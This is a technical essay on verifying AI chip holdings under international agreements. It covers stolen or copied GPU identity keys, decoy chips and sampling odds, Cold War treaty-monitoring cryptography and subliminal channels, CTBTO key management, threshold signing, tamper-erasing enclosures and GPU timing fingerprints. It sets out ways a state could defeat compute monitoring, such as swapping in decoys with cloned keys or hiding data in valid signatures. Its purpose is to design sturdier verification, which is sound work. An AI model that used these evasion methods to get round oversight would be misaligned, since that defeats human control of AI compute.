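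| The manufacturer's file of device secrets | Decoys pass, for any chip in the file | Decoys pass, for any chip in the file | Finds nothing while the originals stay silent | Exposes any decoy that inspectors pick, but genuine chips show no sign of the theft |
| An issuing or root key | Decoys pass, because the state can sign new certificates | Rejects the new keys, unless they got onto the list before it closed | Finds nothing, because each new identity is different | Exposes any decoy that inspectors pick |
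| A firmware-signing key | Altered chip passes, because its identity is genuine | Altered chip passes, because its key is on the list | Finds nothing, because each identity is still in one chip | The chip looks genuine, so inspectors have to read its firmware independently |
| Control of key generation | Decoys pass, because the factory certified the keys | Decoys pass, because the keys went onto the list at manufacture | Finds nothing if the keys differ and the originals stay silent | Exposes any decoy that inspectors pick, but may not reveal how the state got the keys |

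Searching for duplicate device keys works best when the thief and the owner are different people. When researchers cloned an eSIM profile, for example, the two phones competed for the same calls. Under an agreement, the state would control both the original chip and the decoy with the copied key, so it could easily keep the original from using the key.

The manufacturer's file is much more dangerous than a single key because the state would not need to extract anything from its chips. A foreign intelligence agency could steal the file, as GCHQ tried to do with SIM keys, or the manufacturer's own government could demand it. The US government planned to hold such a collection in the 1990s, as O'Gara and colleagues recall. It was to keep a copy of the key in every Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed so that agencies could listen to encrypted phone calls, but the chip never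 came into wide use.

NVIDIA says its factory destroys all copies of the H100's private keys. If so, there is no file of keys to steal. A state that did have such a file could also impersonate a rival's chips, perhaps to support a false accusation.

**Issuing and root keys.** If inspectors only counted valid certificates, a state with one of these keys could give each decoy a new identity, and the inspectors would still get the expected total. If they check chips against a register of keys instead, they hardly need the certificates, so stealing an issuing key does much less damage than it did to DigiNotar's customers. The remaining danger is that the state gets false keys onto the register before it closes, possibly by ordering the manufacturer to include them. An independent count of the chips leaving the factory would reveal the extra keys.

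A state with a **firmware-signing key** could leave its chips where they are and make them report an approved job while they train a prohibited model. A register would not protect against this. If replaceable firmware can read a chip's identity key, the state could also sign firmware that copies the identity keys from all its own chips and leaves the chips working. NVIDIA promises that Blackwell GPUs keep the identity key from firmware, which would rule out this copying, but it has not published enough about the H100 to show whether the same is true of that chip.

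**Key generation.** A factory is supposed to give each chip a random key, but suppose its equipment instead adds 17 to the chip's serial number, cubes the result and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Chips 1, 2 and 3 get the keys 75, 92 and 21, which look unrelated, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate a chip's key from its serial number. A real version would use a strong cipher, so the statistical tests that exposed Estonia's weak keys would not detect the pattern.

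A predictable key generator is worse than a stolen key file because it gives away the keys of new chips until somebody replaces the generator. A stolen file covers only chips made before the theft, and O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about three years.

### Looking for 1,000 decoys

A state could declare 100,000 chips, move 1,000 of them to a hidden site, and leave decoys with copied keys in their place. Every decoy would have a valid certificate and a key on the register, and no two devices would respond with the same identity. The decoys would also pass checks based on response times, because they would be in the right building.

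Asking every chip to complete a long calculation wouldn't necessarily help, because the 99,000 genuine chips could share the decoys' work over the local network, each doing only about 1 per cent more.

The inspectors therefore pick chips at random and examine them. We assume for now that an examination always exposes a decoy. Each pick has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that 100 picks all miss the decoys is about 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 per cent. With 300 picks, it falls to about 5 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of decoys.

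| Decoys among 100,000 chips | Chance that 100 examinations miss them all | Chance that 300 examinations miss them all | Examinations needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 74% | About 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% | About 300 |
| 5,000 | 0.6% | Almost zero | About 60 |

The share of decoys matters much more than the total number of chips. If a state had a million chips and 1 per cent were decoys, examining 300 would still give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one decoy.

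The number of chips to examine also depends on what the agreement treats as a serious violation. Baker and colleagues are concerned with activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and a state that hid 5,000 would have a high chance of being caught. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a much lower threshold of sixteen H100s, so even 100 missing chips would matter. Finding one of the 100 decoys would take almost 3,000 examinations, which is a lot of work but possible.

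Inspectors can also spread the work over several visits. If they examined a fresh random sample of 100 every three months, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of missing all 1,000 decoys over a year, provided the decoys stayed in place.

These figures are too optimistic if inspectors sometimes miss a decoy they examine. If they recognise one only half the time, 300 examinations have a 22 per cent chance of finding no decoys, and it takes about 600 to bring that chance back to 5 per cent.

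### Examining a chip

Inspectors need to do more than check the label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends testing that the equipment works and examining the stickers for signs of tampering. Inspectors could also disconnect the server from every network and run a calculation that only the declared model of chip could finish in time. An empty box with a copied key would fail this test, as would a cheaper GPU.

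The most convincing decoy might be a broken chip of the right model, which would look correct even under a microscope. The same paper cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a state with 100,000 chips would collect about 450 broken ones every year. Requiring states to destroy chips only under supervision would not help unless they also had to hand over broken ones promptly. Otherwise, inspectors should be suspicious of any server that is out of order when they choose it.

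Under an agreement between states, inspectors should choose a position in the hall, go straight there and keep whatever they find in sight until they have finished. The paper instead proposes random return requests, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. This makes sense for export controls, because a smuggled chip may be in another country and hard to bring back in time. But under an agreement between states, the hidden site could be an hour's drive from the declared one, so the state could fetch the genuine chip in time, and the chip would pass any examination.

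Permanent monitoring would make a swap harder. The draft agreement provides for continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips, and treats on-chip mechanisms as one of several options. With cameras and guards at the exits, a state could hardly remove 1,000 GPUs unnoticed. The best time to swap chips would be before the inspectors first arrived, so the inspectors should examine their largest sample at the beginning.

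### When a larger sample does not help

Inspectors need to examine many chips to find a decoy, because decoys are rare. A rigged key generator or a back door in the design would be in every chip from the production run, so inspectors could find it by examining a single chip, if they were able to recognise it.

Baker and colleagues describe how specialists might check a chip for back doors. They would remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the images with the manufacturer's claimed layout. They would then check that the layout matches the circuit design and that the design itself contains no back door. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but the specialists could save time by working on a different layer in each of several identical chips, or by examining only the part that handles security. The process destroys the chips, but even 300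 H100s at $30,000 each would cost only $9 million. A bigger obstacle may be that the specialists would need the chip's design, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

Firmware raises a similar problem, because an altered version may report the approved version's digest. Baker and colleagues suggest physically reading the memory that holds the firmware that runs first, and having the two sides produce the expected digests together instead of accepting the manufacturer's.

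None of this would reveal that someone had copied a key during manufacture. Inspectors might still learn of the copying from an employee. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews partly because they can expose attempts to get around technical checks. But these methods work best when a violation involves many people, and copying a file of keys may involve only one or two.

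## Key arrangements for states that do not trust each other

If someone copied a key at the factory, inspectors would probably never find out, so states might prefer arrangements that prevent any single company or government from copying or misusing the keys. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a similar problem from about 1970. The United States wanted to detect secret nuclear tests with seismic stations on Soviet soil, where the Soviet Union would control everything around them.

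### Seismic stations on a rival's soil

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how the engineers planned to fit the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig out the tube would probably shake the seismometers enough to be detected.

The data still had to cross the host's territory to reach the monitor, the state doing the checking. The monitor feared that the host would replace the data, for example by sending a recording of a quiet day during a test. The host feared that the station would send out other information along with the seismic readings. If the monitor accused the host of a violation, other countries would have to decide whether the evidence was real. The monitor might have fabricated it, or the host might disown genuine data by claiming that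 it was forged. Anderson gives the example of a state that claims the official responsible for the signing key has defected and that the signature therefore proves nothing.

Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, spent years on these problems. The simplest arrangement gives the station and the monitor the same secret key. If the station encrypts its data, the host can't read what is leaving the country. The station can instead send its readings openly, followed by a short code calculated from the readings and the key. The monitor repeats the calculation to detect changes. Once a key is no longer used, the monitor can give it to the host, which can then check that the old codes hid no other information. But anyone who can check such a code can also produce one, so the monitor can't prove to a third country that it didn't make up the data.

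With public-key signatures, the host and every other country can check a signature without being able to forge one. The plan was for both sides to seal the equipment before it generated its own private key, so that no one could keep a copy.

The side that didn't build the equipment would still suspect hidden functions. One solution was for the builder to make several units and let the other side dismantle some. Suppose the monitor builds ten, and the host picks nine to take apart and installs the last. If the monitor has rigged one unit, that unit has a 10 per cent chance of being installed. If it has rigged two, the host will take apart at least one of them, but will detect the rigging only if it recognises the alteration.

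In 1988 Simmons announced a complete solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party contributes its own authentication unit, and the data passes through each unit in turn. Each party has to trust only its own unit, because a forger would need the cooperation of every party. A host that wanted to disown a damaging record could publish its own key and claim that the monitor had used it to forge the record, but if a neutral country had also contributed a unit, that country's signature would still count as evidence.

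Simmons assumed that the sensors worked properly and that cheats could manipulate only the data. That was reasonable for a seismometer set in concrete, but less so for a GPU, which a technician can unplug and carry away.

### Messages hidden in valid signatures

Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures on the same message. A device can send secret information through its choice of signature. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

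A toy signature scheme uses the public numbers 23, 5 and 10. A signature on the number 8 is a pair of numbers, r and s. It is valid if 10<sup>r</sup> × r<sup>s</sup> leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23, as 5<sup>8</sup> does. The pairs (5, 15) and (20, 16) are both valid. A station could send the pair with an odd r to mean "yes" and the pair with an even r to mean "no". The host would see a correct signature on a harmless number either way.

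Simmons found this channel in a different proposal from the seismic stations. As he later told it, the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos contained missiles without revealing which ones. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a silo, since they have 1,024 possible values. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the National Security Agency assumed that the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the discovery, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog questioned the background story, but the mathematics is not in doubt.

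An AI chip that signs inspectors' challenges could also hide data in its signatures. It could reveal a secret model by leaking only the key that encrypts it. A 256-bit key would fit into 32 signatures with one hidden byte each, and for each one the chip would need to try about 256 signatures on average to find one that ended in the right byte. The host could have its own equipment review everything before it left the building. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device for monitoring warheads that sends its data first to the host, which forwards it to the monitor. But a review wouldn't find a message hidden in a valid signature. A scheme with only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with fixed formatting, would be safer.

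The random numbers a chip sends out can also carry hidden messages. In the main design of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, thousands of small circuits on each chip each send a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, when they request permission to keep working. An alternative design replaces the random number with a fixed identifier combined with a counter, because random number generators are hard to check. This would also remove the hidden channel, since anyone could predict the next value.

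### How the test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force because 44 particular countries must ratify it, and only 35 of them had done so by August 2025, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) from the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. The CTBTO already runs the treaty's monitoring network, and had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

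In 1996 Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* advised signing the monitoring stations' data and the commands sent to them, and dividing control of the keys among several parties. It also warned that the states had not yet agreed on whom to trust or which attacks to prepare for.

*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how one monitoring organisation set this up, starting in 1999. The paper doesn't name the organisation, but the details fit the CTBTO, and Crawford had been chief information security officer at the CTBTO's data centre, according to RSA Conference's *Scott Crawford*.

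1. A team at the station has the equipment generate a key pair, with observers present.
2. The observers sign a message containing the public key and send it to a central office.
3. A minimum number of officials from a larger group check the observers' signatures and approve the request.
4. The certificate authority issues the certificate.
5. The station signs its data as close to the sensor as possible.

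The organisation chose DSA, a standard that can only sign, because some governments did not want to export RSA, which can also encrypt. DSA is particularly well suited to subliminal channels. Such a channel matters less in a seismic station than in an AI chip, because the station has few secrets and all member states can see its data.

The requirement that the officials agree before the authority signed was only an administrative rule, and nobody had split the issuing key itself. Someone who took over the certificate authority might therefore have bypassed the officials, as an intruder bypassed DigiNotar's safeguards.

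The system also took a lot of work. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were signing their data. Staff found public-key cryptography hard to learn, and even those who understood the system disliked the burden.

Today station operators handle much of the work. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, which announces an April 2026 course, says operators will learn to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. Member states nominate these operators. The observers matter as much as the signatures, because an operator who could do all this unobserved might certify a key made on a laptop.

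### Sharing the power to certify AI chips

States could also fabricate reports from AI chips or disown real ones. Suppose a report shows that a Chinese data centre used NVIDIA GPUs for a prohibited training run. China could say that the US government had obtained a GPU's key from NVIDIA and forged the report, and NVIDIA could not disprove this. China could also publish the key and then say that anyone might have signed the report.

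**Certificates signed by rival states.** An agreement could require each chip's public key to have certificates from several states as well as from the manufacturer. This would prevent both the manufacturer's own government and a thief with the manufacturer's issuing key from creating valid identities for chips that don't exist. But it would not protect against a copied identity key, because the certificates would also be valid for the clone. The certificates would also add little protection if the states just signed a list from the manufacturer, so each state would need observers at the factory to confirm that the keys came from real chips.

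Following Simmons, each state could instead contribute its own signing component to every server. A report would then need several signatures, so someone who had copied only one state's keys could not forge it. This protects better, but the host would have to allow a rival's hardware next to its most valuable models, and hidden messages would become a serious concern. The host would also physically hold all the components and could try to extract every key.

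**A root key can be split among several holders** so that some of them can recover it without the rest. Suppose the key is 7, and a line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, reaching 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Each of three states gets one of these points. Any two states can draw the line and find where it starts, but one state alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point could start at any height.

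Recombining the shares puts the whole key on one machine, where someone could copy it. In threshold signing, each holder uses its share to produce part of a signature, so the whole key never has to exist in one place. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation considered this but found no practical version for DSA at the time. Researchers had also shown that in some systems a dishonest participant could manipulate key generation and learn the whole key. Threshold signing has since matured enough for companies to use it to protect cryptocurrency.

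If the root key is split among five states so that any three can sign together, two corrupt states can't forge a certificate, but three that refuse can stop the other two from issuing any. Raising the number required makes forgery harder but lets fewer states block issuance. Splitting the root key also doesn't protect the keys below it. If one company still holds a whole issuing key, a thief can steal that key and forge certificates without the root key.

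States could share control of firmware in the same way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a security processor, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip or group of chips. In one version, this processor enforces rules on how the chips are used, and changing those rules requires signatures from several important states or from a large majority. This would limit the damage from a stolen firmware-signing key.

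The processor might also block the chip unless it receives an update about every three months. A group of states could then shut down a rival's AI industry by refusing to sign its updates. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that chips could also stop working permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that authorise their use, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. It also suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft would not affect every chip. A system that only verifies how chips are used avoids the danger of a shutdown, and rivals would probably find it easier to accept.

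### Registers and new keys

States can fix the register of chip identity keys before delivery. A stolen issuing key is then nearly useless, because any new identity it certifies will not be on the register, but a copied identity key still works because it is already listed. If every state signs a digest of each batch's list before the chips ship, none of them can later claim that someone altered the list.

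**New keys installed under joint supervision.** Chips designed to accept new keys could generate them after delivery, while both sides watch. Any copies of the factory keys would then be useless, which no other arrangement in this section achieves.

Crawford and Chadwick describe a preliminary plan for replacing a station's key in which the old key signs the request for the new one. In 1999 Sandia's *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* tested a command that made a station change its key pair and return the new public key. Signing with the old key works for routine replacement, but if somebody may have copied that key, its signature no longer proves that the request came from the station. Observers then have to be at the machine to confirm that the new public key comes from the chip.

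A new key is still no use if the manufacturer has rigged the chip's random number generator. The inspectors can guard against this by contributing to the key, much as cardholders would in Parsovs's proposal for identity cards. Take the public numbers 23 and 5 again:

- The chip picks 4 and publishes the remainder of 5<sup>4</sup> after division by 23, which is 4.
- The inspectors pick 3, publish the remainder of 5<sup>3</sup>, which is 10, and give the 3 to the chip privately.
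- The chip adds the two secrets to get its new private key, 7.
- Anyone can calculate the public key by multiplying the published numbers. The result is 40, which leaves 17, the same remainder as 5<sup>7</sup>.

The key is the sum of a secret number chosen by the chip, here 4, and one chosen by the inspectors, here 3. Someone who could predict the chip's 4 would still not know the inspectors' 3, and the inspectors can't use the key to fabricate evidence because they don't know the 4. Before the chip receives the inspectors' number, it has to publish a commitment that fixes its own number without revealing it. Otherwise, a rigged chip could choose a number that made the total equal a key the manufacturer already knew. The host also must not see the 3 on its way to the chip, which is difficult to guarantee in the host's own building.

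Supervising the installation of new keys would be slow but feasible. If a team needed ten minutes for a server with eight GPUs, 100,000 GPUs would take about 2,100 hours of work, which ten teams working 40-hour weeks could finish in roughly five weeks. Supervision would not stop the host from extracting the new keys after the teams left, or prevent a back door in the chip from leaking them.

### Open designs and sampled chips

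The flexHEG proposal (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would make only the security parts of a GPU's design public, so inspectors could check them for back doors without NVIDIA publishing the whole design, which it is unlikely to do. Its guarantee processor could build on existing open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Specialists from each side would review the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that they match it.

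*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds precautions for the chips that nobody takes apart. An international body or several member states, rather than the manufacturer, would test every guarantee processor. Each production line's chips would go to randomly chosen test sites, so a manufacturer working with one corrupt site could not ensure that its altered chips went there. The chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging.

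These checks make it much harder to put a rigged key generator or a back door in every chip. A cheat would be safer altering only a few chips, because a small sample probably wouldn't include any of them. Sampling also can't reveal whether keys have been copied.

A chip that only verifies other people's signatures doesn't need to hold a secret. In the off-switch design, the authorisers' public keys are built into the circuit, so an attacker who photographs every layer finds no secret to steal, and inspectors can photograph the layers to check that the keys are the agreed ones. A chip that proves its own identity by signing must hold a secret, so this design helps with controlling chips but not with counting them.

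### Enclosures that erase the key

The flexHEG design puts the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor inside one sealed enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, they trigger erasure of the private key. The enclosure could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many tiny fuses. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set it off remotely.

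Monitoring equipment for arms control already uses tamper-protected signing keys on a smaller scale. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described cameras, motion detectors and door switches that sign their own data. Their enclosures destroy the private key when they detect tampering. But a GPU is harder to enclose than a door switch, because it produces far more heat and needs very fast connections to other chips.

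An enclosure mainly protects against an owner who wants to extract keys. It would make physical attacks such as TEE.fail much harder, but it can't protect against copies made before it was sealed. Enclosures could also erase keys by accident. If one in a thousand did so each year, a state with 100,000 chips would have about 100 chips a year that couldn't identify themselves, and could hide a few deliberate attacks among them. Inspectors would have to examine every failed unit and either install a new key or remove the unit.

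These enclosures don't yet exist for AI chips. The flexHEG proposal estimates that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years, and predicts that early systems will rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

### Identifying a GPU without the vendor's key

Inspectors may be able to recognise a GPU by its small manufacturing differences, without using any key that NVIDIA installed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, 2026) tested this on five rented GPUs of different models, using a program that measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to read from different parts of memory.

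The pattern was very stable, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles in reads of about 350 cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090. The method also distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but that was an easy test because the two products have different numbers of processing units. The paper relies on earlier research for evidence that the method could separate two GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel's test on 24 identical H200s is more relevant to an inspector.

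The measurements also revealed the type of GPU. An H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66, and reads between the groups took 31 cycles longer. A B200, made of two pieces of silicon, had two groups of 74 with a 30-cycle delay. An older V100 had no such groups. A host that billed for a B200 but supplied something older would have to imitate the B200's pattern.

The researchers checked the GPUs' locations by timing messages between them and computers in known places. With 168 usable measurements, they placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed the V100 within 270 km. A cruder test of a machine in Sofia could not rule out Reykjavik as its location.

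Nobody tested the method against a host trying to deceive the verifier. The paper names a dishonest provider as the adversary and reports stability under "adversarial load", but this means only that the GPU was busy and its memory nearly full. It also argues that a host could not relay a challenge to another GPU, because the other GPU would have a different timing pattern. This assumes that the timings are real. A host that controls the machine could record the true GPU's pattern, move the GPU elsewhere and have a decoy report the recorded numbers. The certificate's digests would reveal later changes to the numbers, but they can't show that a GPU produced those numbers. The researchers limit their claim to cooperative hosts.

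The method would be more useful during a visit. Inspectors could disconnect a server, start it from their own disk, record each GPU's pattern and repeat the measurement on their next visit. A decoy with a copied key would then also have to match the original GPU's pattern. This would limit the damage from copied keys and reduce the need to trust NVIDIA, but it couldn't replace the visits.

### Chips already sold

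NVIDIA alone installed the identity keys in the GPUs it has already sold, and no later ceremony can establish whether anyone kept copies. Nobody can replace the keys either, because they are in fuses. States could still add several protections:

- **New certificates and a register:** Inspectors could visit each declared chip, record its public key and behaviour, and sign a certificate for it. This would settle which chips the state had shown them, but not whether it had hidden others.
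- **Seals and cameras:** These make it harder to remove a chip after the first visit, and don't depend on its key.
- **A separate security module:** The flexHEG proposal suggests that a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Both sides could supervise the creation of its key. But the key would identify the card and not the GPUs behind it, so the inspectors would also have to seal the server.
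- **New firmware:** A small processor already inside the GPU might be able to take over some of the guarantee processor's work after an update. This would be the cheapest option, but it would leave NVIDIA in control.

New firmware could require several states to approve each later update. However, the GPU's permanent startup code would still accept anything signed with NVIDIA's key, so NVIDIA, or someone who had stolen the key, could sign another version without that requirement. The states could lock NVIDIA's signing key in a jointly controlled HSM, but they would have to trust the company's claim that no other copy existed.

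The flexHEG proposal concedes that a system built on existing chips would "not be entirely trustworthy", because no international body had watched their production. It recommends relying on it only temporarily, alongside inspections and ordinary intelligence work. An agreement could also require frequent inspections for older chips and less frequent ones for chips whose keys both sides had watched being made.
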